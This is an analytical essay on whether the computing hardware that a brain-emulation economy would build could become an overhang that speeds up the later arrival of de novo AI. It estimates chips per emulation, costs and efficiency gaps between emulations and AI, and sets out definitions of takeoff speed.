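# Would hardware built for brain emulations make a later arrival of de novo AI more abrupt?

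## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modeling a person's brain on a computer in enough detail that the model would think and act as that person does. Each running copy is an emulation, or "em", as the economist Robin Hanson calls it in his book about the society that ems might form. De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch, without copying anyone's brain. A world that had emulations first could still build de novo AI later.

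Emulations would need enormous amounts of computing hardware. In an economy where they did most of the work, computers would be the main capital good, and investors would keep adding them as long as one more emulation could earn enough to pay for its share of the hardware. De novo AI of similar ability would probably need far less. When someone finished the software for such an AI, the world might therefore already have the hardware to run it in huge numbers, or at great speed, without waiting for new chip factories. For example, if an emulation took a thousand times the hardware of an equally able AI, pausing one emulation would make room for a thousand AIs. The question is whether such a surplus would make the arrival of AI more abrupt than in a world that never built emulations. The answer bears on whether emulation should come first, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 14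 of *Superintelligence* (2014), counted a less explosive arrival of AI among the advantages of that order.

### Copying a brain and designing a mind

Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), divides making an emulation into three steps: scanning a brain, building a model from the scan, and running the model. Chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* describes how this might be done. Technicians would preserve a brain after death, perhaps by turning the tissue into a kind of glass, and cut it into thin slices for electron microscopes to image. Software would trace the neurons and synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) through the stack of images, and would attach to each a mathematical model of how neurons or synapses of that type behave. A large computer would then run the result, with a virtual or robotic body so that the mind has something to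 perceive and act on.

Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to match the outward results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't.

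Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulating a brain requires a list of its parts, a map of how they connect, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. It doesn't require knowing how thinking works. For example, if oscillations turn out to matter for how the brain ties concepts together, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if no one knew they mattered.

Emulating a brain with less understanding of how it works takes more computing. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which one might model a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Each step down requires much more computing but less understanding of what each part is for. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants settled on levels four to six, which run from networks of individually firing neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals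 inside parts of a cell. Emulators can't choose a less detailed level without knowing that the detail they drop makes no difference. The first teams may lack the experience to tell, so early emulations may run in more detail than later ones need.

The designer of a de novo AI doesn't have to copy the brain, just as a pocket calculator can do long division without simulating one. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and warns that the most efficient methods "need not resemble the brain's ways". Imitating the brain's methods on a computer may also be wasteful. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, evolution could use only the learning methods that chemistry allows, and much of the brain's activity has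 nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful emulation has to reproduce all of this, which is partly why the memo's estimate for running one at human speed is tens of thousands of top-end AI chips.

The efficiency gap is the amount of hardware needed for one emulation divided by the amount needed for one de novo AI of similar ability. The argument about surplus hardware depends on this ratio being large. It probably is, but the definition of de novo AI doesn't guarantee it, and the first AI to match a person could be inefficient and need a lot of hardware. Training an AI system also takes far more computing than using it once, as Carlsmith notes, so a stock of machines that is very large for running an AI may not be especially large for training one.

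On present trends, de novo AI will arrive before human brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts AI with general human-level ability within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and human emulation some time after that. According to the memo, the most advanced model of a whole animal in 2026 is of a roundworm with about 300 neurons, and it reproduces basic crawling but cannot learn. The question is therefore how emulation hardware would affect the arrival of AI if emulations did come first.

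### Hardware overhang

The surplus is usually called "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang", but people use these terms for several different things. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies the term to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the owners of that hardware use it for AI, there will probably be a great many powerful AIs as soon as there is one. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI will stay rare for a while.

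Other writers use the term differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that a plurality of the friends its author asked took the phrase to mean only that hardware sufficient for human-level AI already exists; the author prefers to use it for how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. The argument about emulations needs the AI Impacts sense, because it depends on how many copies of a finished AI the existing machines could run. The "if" in that definition also applies to the argument, since emulations would already be using the machines and somebody would have to divert them.

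Bostrom's version, in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, is similar but mentions speed as well as numbers. When human-level software appears, he argues, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies very fast. How far a new AI could expand depends on how much hardware one copy needs. In Bostrom's example, the system runs on an ordinary personal computer, and a project could scale it up by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars. Scaling it up would cost far more if it needed a supercomputer. More hardware allows extra copies and, for software that splits well across processors, extra speed. Bostrom considers it less straightforward whether more hardware also produces better thinking.

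Chapter 4 describes two other reserves that a new AI might draw on. Content overhang is ready-made knowledge, such as the internet, that becomes usable once a system can understand it. Bostrom imagines an AI that reads with the comprehension of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. This reserve exists only if the system reaches human level without having already absorbed the material, so a language model that learned from internet text from the start has already used much of it. Algorithm overhang, which Bostrom thinks possible but perhaps less likely, consists of improvements to the program that people have designed in advance. Emulations would presumably go on writing books and code, and might add to both reserves, but the case for treating emulation as a special source of abruptness depends on the hardware.

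### Bostrom's equation

Each kind of overhang is a way for a system to improve cheaply, and Bostrom has a schematic equation for this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. Recalcitrance can change as the work proceeds. Bostrom compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because there are few places left to put them.

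He divides optimization power by where it comes from:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

The terms stand for the work the AI does on itself, the work of the team building it, and whatever the team can use from everybody else, such as better chips or published research. At first the AI contributes little. If its share later exceeds the other two combined, the process has passed what Bostrom calls the crossover, and from then on each gain in ability adds noticeably to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance is constant, that feedback produces exponential growth.

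A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, the bottom of the fraction. Once the software works, making more copies or running them faster requires only access to more computers, which is easy to get if the computers already exist. Emulations would also affect the top of the fraction, because they would be part of the world's research effort, perhaps a very large part, well before any de novo AI could contribute. Bostrom notes that the expression is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. It can help us work out whether a given factor raises or lowers the rate of change, but it can't predict dates.

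### What "abrupt" can mean

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. People call a takeoff abrupt for at least three reasons, and a stock of hardware may affect some of these more than others.

One meaning of "abrupt" is a jump above trend, or discontinuity. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes the definition by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which a discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have suggested. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been rising by five points a year and a single advance adds fifty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The result depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Hanson thinks emulations could bring an economy that doubles in months.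 A gain equal to twenty years of progress at today's pace might equal far less time at that economy's pace, and so would hardly count as a jump to an observer inside it.

Another meaning of "abrupt" is that the takeoff is short in calendar time. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. This is independent of whether there is any jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. People often confuse speed with smoothness. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to calling a smooth takeoff "slow", because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner.

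Some definitions of takeoff speed stop working once emulations have arrived. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In Hanson's emulation economy, output would have doubled within a year long before anyone built de novo AI. Christiano's test would therefore apply to the arrival of emulations and couldn't be used again for the later arrival of AI.

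The remaining sense is a takeoff that is short as experienced by the minds living through it. An emulation on fast hardware does more thinking per calendar day than a biological person does, and the ratio is its speedup. The takeoff's length for the emulation is its calendar length multiplied by the speedup. Bostrom's example in chapter 14 uses a speedup of 100,000, at which six months of calendar time contains fifty thousand years of work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the limit with current chip-to-chip connections at about five, which turns six months into two and a half years. Biological humans would get six months either way, so a takeoff that is abrupt for them could be leisurely for emulations. The extra subjective time helps emulations less if the surplus hardware lets the AI run faster than they do, because the AI then does more thinking in the same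 months.

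## How much computing would an emulation economy build?

The hardware that one emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail it has to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap measured this requirement in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Its estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, a range too wide to constrain the answer much. Even across the levels of detail that most of the workshop's participants favoured, the estimates differ by a factor of ten million. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's figures as 10¹⁸ for a network of firing neurons, 10²² for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that also tracks their chemistry.

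The roadmap also forecast when a million dollars would buy that much processing. For the network of firing neurons, the date was 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers and 2019 on the trend for supercomputers. The supercomputer forecast was roughly right about speed but far too low on price. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, had passed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million.

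### Processing, memory and connections

Zanichelli and colleagues get narrower estimates by counting the operations in two particular models of the brain. In the simpler model, a neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it crosses a threshold. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five electrically linked compartments with equations for their ion channels, and each synapse briefly weakens or strengthens according to its recent activity. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the same report, puts the human brain at about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and one to three petabytes (one to three million gigabytes) of memory.

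An emulation could need more computing than either model does. Both omit long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulation built on either couldn't form new memories. They also omit glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that modulate how neurons respond. The requirements would also rise if a faithful emulation needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, as some researchers suspect it might.

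Memory is now a bigger obstacle than processing speed. A chip has to fetch a synapse's current state from memory before updating it. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, but the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold, and the speed of the links between chips only 1.4-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues report that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

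The links matter because one brain would span thousands of chips, and its neurons would constantly send signals from one chip to another. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, it ran at about 1/120th of real-time speed.

### From operations to chips

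The same memo converts the requirements into a number of chips. Its author, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, says Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, including the one with this derivation. The arithmetic is easy to check, and the starting figures come from the 2025 report's more detailed model. The later assumptions are more doubtful.

The calculation begins with the simplest way to run the model, which is to update everything 10,000 times a second:

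170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS

Synapses account for 98% of the total. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work. Its fastest circuits handle only the dense matrix arithmetic that AI relies on, so they don't help here. Dividing the total by that rate gives about 209,000 H100s. The chips would also have to read every synapse from memory at every step, which raises the number to between 400,000 and a million.

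Almost all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates happen when no signal has arrived. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating all the change since the last signal in a single step. This takes about 100 operations per signal. At one signal per second, the simple method uses 80,000 operations, 800 times as many.

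The saving for the whole brain is only about 10- to 50-fold, because the neuron equations still have to run at every step and graphics chips are slow at fetching data from scattered places in memory. According to the memo, the low end of this range is easier to defend, since nobody has published benchmarks for event-driven simulation across tens of thousands of chips. Adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles the computing, and using lower-precision numbers halves it. The memo's final estimate is about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS.

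Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the amount of memory, because a synapse takes up space whether or not anything is happening to it. With plasticity included, the state of all the synapses comes to about 5 petabytes, or 3.5 petabytes at lower precision. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so:

3.5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 H100s

The memo rounds this to 40,000. The arithmetic alone would need only about 5,000, so most of the processing power would sit idle.

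The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. The lower numbers depend on pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses to save memory. The central case prunes the brain to about 2 petabytes. Nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations, and it isn't obvious that someone who lost so many synapses would still be the same person. Even 40,000 could be too low. According to the appendix, the variables governing plasticity may need full precision, which would raise the memory to 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 chips. For a first emulation, 20,000 therefore looks optimistic, but it's convenient to use because everything that follows scales in proportion to it.

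### How many emulations could today's chips run?

People who track AI hardware count it in H100-equivalents. The memo assumes a world stock of 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. These numbers draw on a published scenario of rapid AI progress, AI 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year.

So far the assumption has held up well. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a 2026 essay from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. At that rate, about 42 million would be running and 52 million would have been sold by the end of 2026. The memo's 40 million is close to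 the number running and about a quarter below the number sold.

At 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, 40 million could run 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, enough for another 100 emulations.

These conversions are rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the memo counts chips by their memory. For example, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's processing speed and a similar amount of memory. A stock of Trainium2 chips would therefore hold about 50% more emulations than the same number of H100-equivalents made up of actual H100s.

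### When could an emulation earn its keep?

An emulation economy can't start until an emulation's work is worth more than the hardware it runs on. At the memo's assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour. Rents have since risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The table shows how far the cost of an emulation would have to fall to match that of a senior professional at $200 an hour (the memo's comparison) or a worker at $40.

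| Chips per emulation | Price per chip-hour | Cost per hour | Fall needed to reach $200 | Fall needed to reach $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.00 | $20,000 | 100-fold | 500-fold |
| 20,000 | $2.00 | $40,000 | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 20,000 | $2.74 | $54,800 | 274-fold | 1,370-fold |
| 40,000 | $2.74 | $109,600 | 548-fold | 2,740-fold |

The gap is smaller if the emulation runs faster than real time on the same chips. At five times human speed, about the limit according to the memo, the $40,000 buys five hours of work, so each hour costs 40 times the professional's wage. Some people might also pay far more than $200 an hour for a particular mind, which could support a few emulations but probably not an economy of them.

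Owning the machines instead of renting them lowers the cost only a little. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each including the building and equipment. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to $1.14 an hour per H100-equivalent, before electricity.

Even if the chips were free, electricity would make an emulation more expensive than the $200-an-hour professional. The New Carlisle site has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so an emulation running on 20,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 31 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $2,500 an hour, more than twelve times what the professional costs. To compete, emulations would therefore need hardware or software that uses much less energy,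 as well as chips that are cheap to make.

Comparing the Earth Simulator with El Capitan gives a very rough idea of how long a 200-fold fall in price might take. If the price of memory fell as fast as the memory in leading machines grew between 2004 and 2024, it would take about 17 years. If it fell as fast as their processing power grew, it would take ten. Memory limits emulations, so the longer figure is the better guide, unless the software improves too.

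### Cheaper hardware or leaner emulations

The cost of an emulation is the number of chips it needs multiplied by the price of a chip-hour, so a 200-fold saving can come from either factor. The choice makes no difference to an employer comparing an emulation with a person. It makes a very large difference to how much hardware would be around when de novo AI arrived:

| How the cost falls to $200 an hour | H100-equivalents per emulation | Price per chip-hour | Stock for a million emulations |
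|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware becomes 200 times cheaper | 20,000 | 1 cent | 20 billion |
| Hardware and software each improve about 14-fold | 1,400 | 14 cents | 1.4 billion |
| Emulations need 200 times less hardware | 100 | $2 | 100 million |

Pausing one emulation frees 20,000 H100-equivalents if only the hardware improves, but 100 if only the software improves. In the software case, the total computing stock for a million emulations is no bigger than the memo's forecast of what the world will have at the end of 2027 anyway. The efficiency gap between an emulation and a given de novo AI is also 200 times smaller than in the hardware case. Anyone who argues for an overhang by combining today's hardware requirement with a large emulation population is assuming, usually without saying so, that most of the saving comes from hardware.

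More efficient emulation software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of machines, though. In each row of the table, a million emulations cost $200 million an hour, or about $1.75 trillion a year. The stock of hardware is that spending divided by the price of a chip-hour. If a programmer found a way to run emulations on a tenth of the hardware and total spending stayed the same, the owners would keep all their machines and run ten times as many emulations. The stock therefore depends on hardware prices and total spending, while better emulation software reduces the number of AIs that could replace each emulation.

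The software could probably be made much leaner. The memo notes that Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's performance, 10¹⁵ FLOPS, is about a thousandth of what a detailed emulation needs, though a program could match that performance without being any particular person. Engineers could close some of the gap through distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour. The memo's guess is that this could work for the next few seconds of a person's responses, but it expresses much less confidence that distillation could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. A distilled copy that diverges from the original after a week might still be useful for short jobs.

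The hardware could also become more specialized. Intel's Hala Point, an event-driven research machine, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take 75 such machines by neuron count and more than 1,300 by synapse count. Emulations would leave most of an H100's processing power unused, so chips designed for them would probably have more memory and much less arithmetic hardware. The same stock of chips would then amount to a different number of H100-equivalents for running emulations than for running AI.

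Both kinds of improvement seem likely, and software would probably improve especially quickly after the first successful emulation, as developers learned which details they could leave out.

 Later sections of the argument need a definite number to work with, though, and the simplest choice is to hold the software fixed.

### A reference case

One million emulations running in real time, each on 20,000 H100-equivalents, would need 20 billion H100-equivalents in total. That is 500 times the memo's assumed stock for the end of 2026.

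Nobody would build the reference case's 20 billion H100-equivalents from present-day equipment. At New Carlisle's $50,000 each, they would cost $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of world output. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the total power draw of the world's AI chips at just over 10 gigawatts at the start of the year, which is less power per chip than New Carlisle's capacity implies. Even at that lower rate, 20 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 13 terawatts, nearly four times the world's average electricity generation. The reference case therefore describes a stock with the same capacity but much cheaper and more efficient parts.

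A world without emulations might also reach 20 billion H100-equivalents, so a stock of that size wouldn't by itself distinguish an emulation-first world from one that had kept building data centers for AI. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass that level in about six and a half years. That would take nine more doublings, and shortages of power or money could easily stop the growth sooner.

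The reference case of a million emulations is also closer to the start of an emulation economy than to its mature form. Replacing all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take 70 trillion H100-equivalents, at 20,000 each.

### How fast would the stock grow?

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that doubles about every month, possibly faster. Today's economy can build machines more quickly than it can raise and train people to work with them, so extra machines bring diminishing returns. In an emulation economy, computer factories in effect make workers too. Competition among copies pushes wages down towards the cost of the hardware, and the population grows as fast as factories can supply that hardware.

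Hanson supports the monthly figure partly with history. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years since industry took over. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson also argues that today's factories can make machines worth as much as their own within a few months. Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the factory argument is weakest for chips, the product that matters most here, because a leading chip plant takes years to build. Even in the current boom, new AI computing capacity takes nine months to double, according to Epoch AI.

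Monthly doubling also requires much cheaper hardware than the wage comparison does. Suppose that an emulation earns $200 an hour around the clock, or $146,000 a month, and that its owner spends all of it on hardware for more emulations. For the population to double in a month, the hardware for one emulation can cost at most:

$146,000 / ln 2 ≈ $210,000

At New Carlisle's prices, it costs $1 billion. The cost would have to fall almost 5,000-fold, and further once the growing supply of workers pushed wages down. An emulation economy could therefore grow slowly for years, with emulations earning enough to cover their costs, before it reached Hanson's pace.

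If it did reach that pace, the reference case would soon be out of date. A million emulations would become a billion in ten months, and with unchanged software the stock of hardware would grow from 20 billion H100-equivalents to 20 trillion. The amount of hardware in place when de novo AI arrived would then depend heavily on the month it arrived.

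## How many de novo AIs could run on the same machines?

An emulation in the reference case uses 20,000 H100-equivalents. A session with one of the large AI models of 2026 uses between a small fraction of a chip and a few chips. Those models can't do everything a person can, so the comparison is biased in AI's favor. There are still good reasons to expect that an AI that could do everything a person can would be much more efficient than an emulation.

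### Matching a brain and copying one

Carlsmith counts a machine as matching the brain if it performs the same tasks, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as the average referee's. An emulation also has to keep track of 170 trillion synapses, including any that the task doesn't need.

Carlsmith's 2020 estimate is based mainly on how much computing a model of the brain would need if it kept only the detail that affects performance, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain, such as the retina, whose work artificial systems could already approximate, and used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit on its computing. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹. A successful emulation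 would rule out the highest numbers by showing that about 10¹⁸ is enough, but it wouldn't show how to write an AI that needs less.

Emulating a brain takes more computing power than matching its performance. AI Impacts lists figures for Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail that range from a thousand to ten billion times Carlsmith's central estimate. The emulation in the reference case is at the low end, at 300 to 1,000 times that estimate.

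The gap in chips is larger than the gap in arithmetic, because an emulation needs its 20,000 chips for their memory and leaves most of their processing power idle. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of the matrix units in AI chips at around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip could in principle supply Carlsmith's central estimate. But Epoch AI assumes that companies running models get only 5% to 30% of peak speed in practice. At those rates the AI would need 3 to 20 chips, and the efficiency gap would be 1,000 to 6,000. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the AI would need 100 chips even at peak speed, and the gap would be 200.

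Comparing memory leads to a similar answer. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a benchmark by the Belgian research institute imec, puts the weights of Kimi K3, a leading open model, at 1.4 terabytes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An emulation holds about 2 petabytes after pruning and 3.5 before, which is 1,400 to 2,500 times as much as Kimi K3's weights.

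Many sessions of an AI model can also share one copy of its weights, which emulations can't do with their synapses for long. In aistack's test, one copy of Kimi K3's weights served 16 sessions at once, and each session needed only its own working memory on top. Two copies of an emulated person start with identical synapses, but each soon needs its own full set because they learn different things. A de novo AI that learned on the job by changing its weights would lose this advantage. At Kimi K3's size, each such AI would fill the memory of about 18 H100s, making the gap roughly 1,100-fold.

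### How much hardware does an AI worker use now?

To compare AI sessions with people, we need to know how much a model has to write to do a person's work. Epoch AI estimates this in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, using two methods. The first converts the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, into roughly 8 tokens a second. The second counts the tokens a model uses on software tasks that take a person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million, so it would have to produce 28 to 280 tokens a second to keep pace. The second method is more useful here because it measures finished work.

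The table applies that rate to three tests of Kimi K3. In the smallest, aistack ran it on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips because it wouldn't fit on eight chips of the previous generation. NVIDIA (2026) reports the other two, a result on 48 GB300 chips and a provisional one on 32 of the newer Rubin chips. Each chip used in these tests has 288 gigabytes of memory, 3.6 times as much as an H100. The table counts chips by memory because the reference case does so for emulations.

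| Hardware | Tokens per second, all sessions | H100s with the same memory | H100s per human-speed worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | 122 | 29 | 7 to 66 |
| 48 GB300s | 2,210 | 173 | 2 to 22 |
| 32 Rubins | 41,414 | 115 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

The same model needs almost a hundred times as much hardware per worker in the first row as in the last. This is partly because aistack tested a small self-hosted machine, while Nvidia tuned its own systems for a benchmark. Counting by arithmetic instead of memory would double or triple the Rubin figures. Kimi K3 may also need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the same job. It solved 86% of aistack's coding tasks, against 62.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though some of the tasks may have been in its training data.

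A second benchmark shows a similar spread between chips. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and keeps adding AI agents until they slow down too much. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per H200, which is an H100 with more memory, and 57.5 per GB300. NVIDIA gives the speed target as 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis lists 20. The H200 could probably do better, since NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup but Artificial Analysis had to assemble the H200 setup itself.

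Estimates for whole companies are lower still. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Those workers work eight hours a day, so an AI that works around the clock, as an emulation could, counts as three. The estimate is therefore about 0.2 H100-equivalents per AI, with an interval from 0.005 to 3.6. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates about half an H100-hour per hour of expert work.

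These conversions apply only to tasks that the models can already do. The first AI to match people at everything might be a much bigger model or might need to think at great length about each problem, and either would take more hardware. A range of 1 to 100 H100-equivalents per AI allows for this and is higher than most of the measurements.

### Replacing a million emulations

The number of AIs that the emulations' hardware could run is:

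AIs = emulations × chips per emulation × share of capacity usable for AI / chips per AI

In the reference case, a million emulations use 20 billion H100-equivalents. If all of that capacity suits AI and each AI needs one H100-equivalent, the efficiency gap is 20,000 and the machines could run 20 billion AIs. If each AI needs 100 H100-equivalents, the gap is 200 and they could run 200 million. These figures are illustrative, and the hundredfold range reflects only uncertainty about how much hardware each AI needs. The next table starts from 10 H100-equivalents per AI and also varies the other inputs.

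| Case | Emulations | AIs per emulation | Total AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 2,000 | 2 billion |
| Each AI needs 100 H100-equivalents | 1 million | 200 | 200 million |
| Each emulation needs 40,000 | 1 million | 4,000 | 4 billion |
| Each emulation needs 2,000, and owners build fewer machines | 1 million | 200 | 200 million |
| Each emulation needs 2,000, and owners run more emulations | 10 million | 200 | 2 billion |
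| Only a tenth of the capacity suits AI | 1 million | 200 | 200 million |

The fourth and fifth cases give the same number of AIs per emulation, but their totals differ tenfold. The total is needed to estimate how much work AI could do. The number per emulation measures how far AIs would outnumber the emulations already at work, and it depends less on the size of the economy.

It also shows how much a small diversion of hardware could achieve. At a gap of 2,000, pausing 1% of the million emulations would make room for 20 million AIs, about 20 for every emulation still running. At a gap of 10, pausing 1% would make room for 100,000 AIs, and emulations would still outnumber them ten to one. (Whether anyone could obtain the machines is a separate matter.)

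Owners could also use the hardware to run fewer AIs faster, although AA-AgentPerf shows that each chip supports fewer agents when they have to run faster. AI 2027 forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing. If the company had a fifth of the 100 million H100-equivalents projected for that date, each AI would use about 1.2 of them. Emulations would struggle to exceed five times human speed on current hardware, so comparing the number of AIs with the number of emulations may understate how much more work the AIs could do.

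### Emulations would get leaner

The efficiency gap would probably be largest just after the first emulation ran. Hanson and Bostrom both expect the amount of computing an emulation needs to fall substantially early on. With a working emulation, engineers could remove a detail, run it again, and see whether the person still thought and behaved the same way. They could then replace the equations for each neuron with simpler ones, and perhaps distill whole groups of neurons into small artificial networks.

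This could eliminate the gap in arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPS is based largely on what a simplified model of the brain would need, so a very well-optimized emulation might need no more.

Memory use would be harder to cut. Even if engineers stored each synapse in a single byte, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 2,100 H100s, still 210 times as many as an AI that needs 10. Deleting nine-tenths of the synapses would reduce this to about 210 H100s, or 21 times as many as the AI needs, but a copy with so few of the original connections might not be the same person.

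A reader commenting on Hanson's essay *Can Human-Like Software Win?* suggests that most jobs would need only part of a human mind. An emulated help-line worker could do without the capacity to take offence, and a programmer without the desire for glory. Removing each trait would free some hardware. After enough removals, the software would be closer to a designed AI than to an emulation, and its owners would already have gained much of the available efficiency. A de novo AI that arrived later would therefore add less.

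Hanson also questions whether designed software would win everywhere. Hanson argues that once both kinds of mind run on the same sort of hardware, the outcome depends on the quality of the software, and that human-like software has the advantage of fitting existing languages, firms, laws and governments. The efficiency gap might therefore be large for writing code and small for managing people. But several usual arguments for designed software, such as better memory and easier self-modification, don't depend on hardware, and Hanson doesn't show that a good fit with institutions would outweigh them. Many people also already use AI models at work, which suggests that designed software can learn to fit in.

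De novo AI would improve during the same period, because developers in an emulation economy would want cheaper workers. More efficient emulations would narrow the gap only if their software improved faster than AI software. That seems likely in the first few years, when emulations would have the most unnecessary detail to remove, but it is hard to say what would happen later.

### Would emulation hardware suit AI?

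Emulations and AI both need a lot of fast memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* finds that the H200 is competitive when it serves a few users but falls behind at high volumes because it has too little memory. Nvidia's GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, and SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times the GB200's performance per dollar, even though each chip costs 20% more to own and run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOPS. Emulations need plenty of memory and fast links, so machines built for them would have much of what it takes to run AI.

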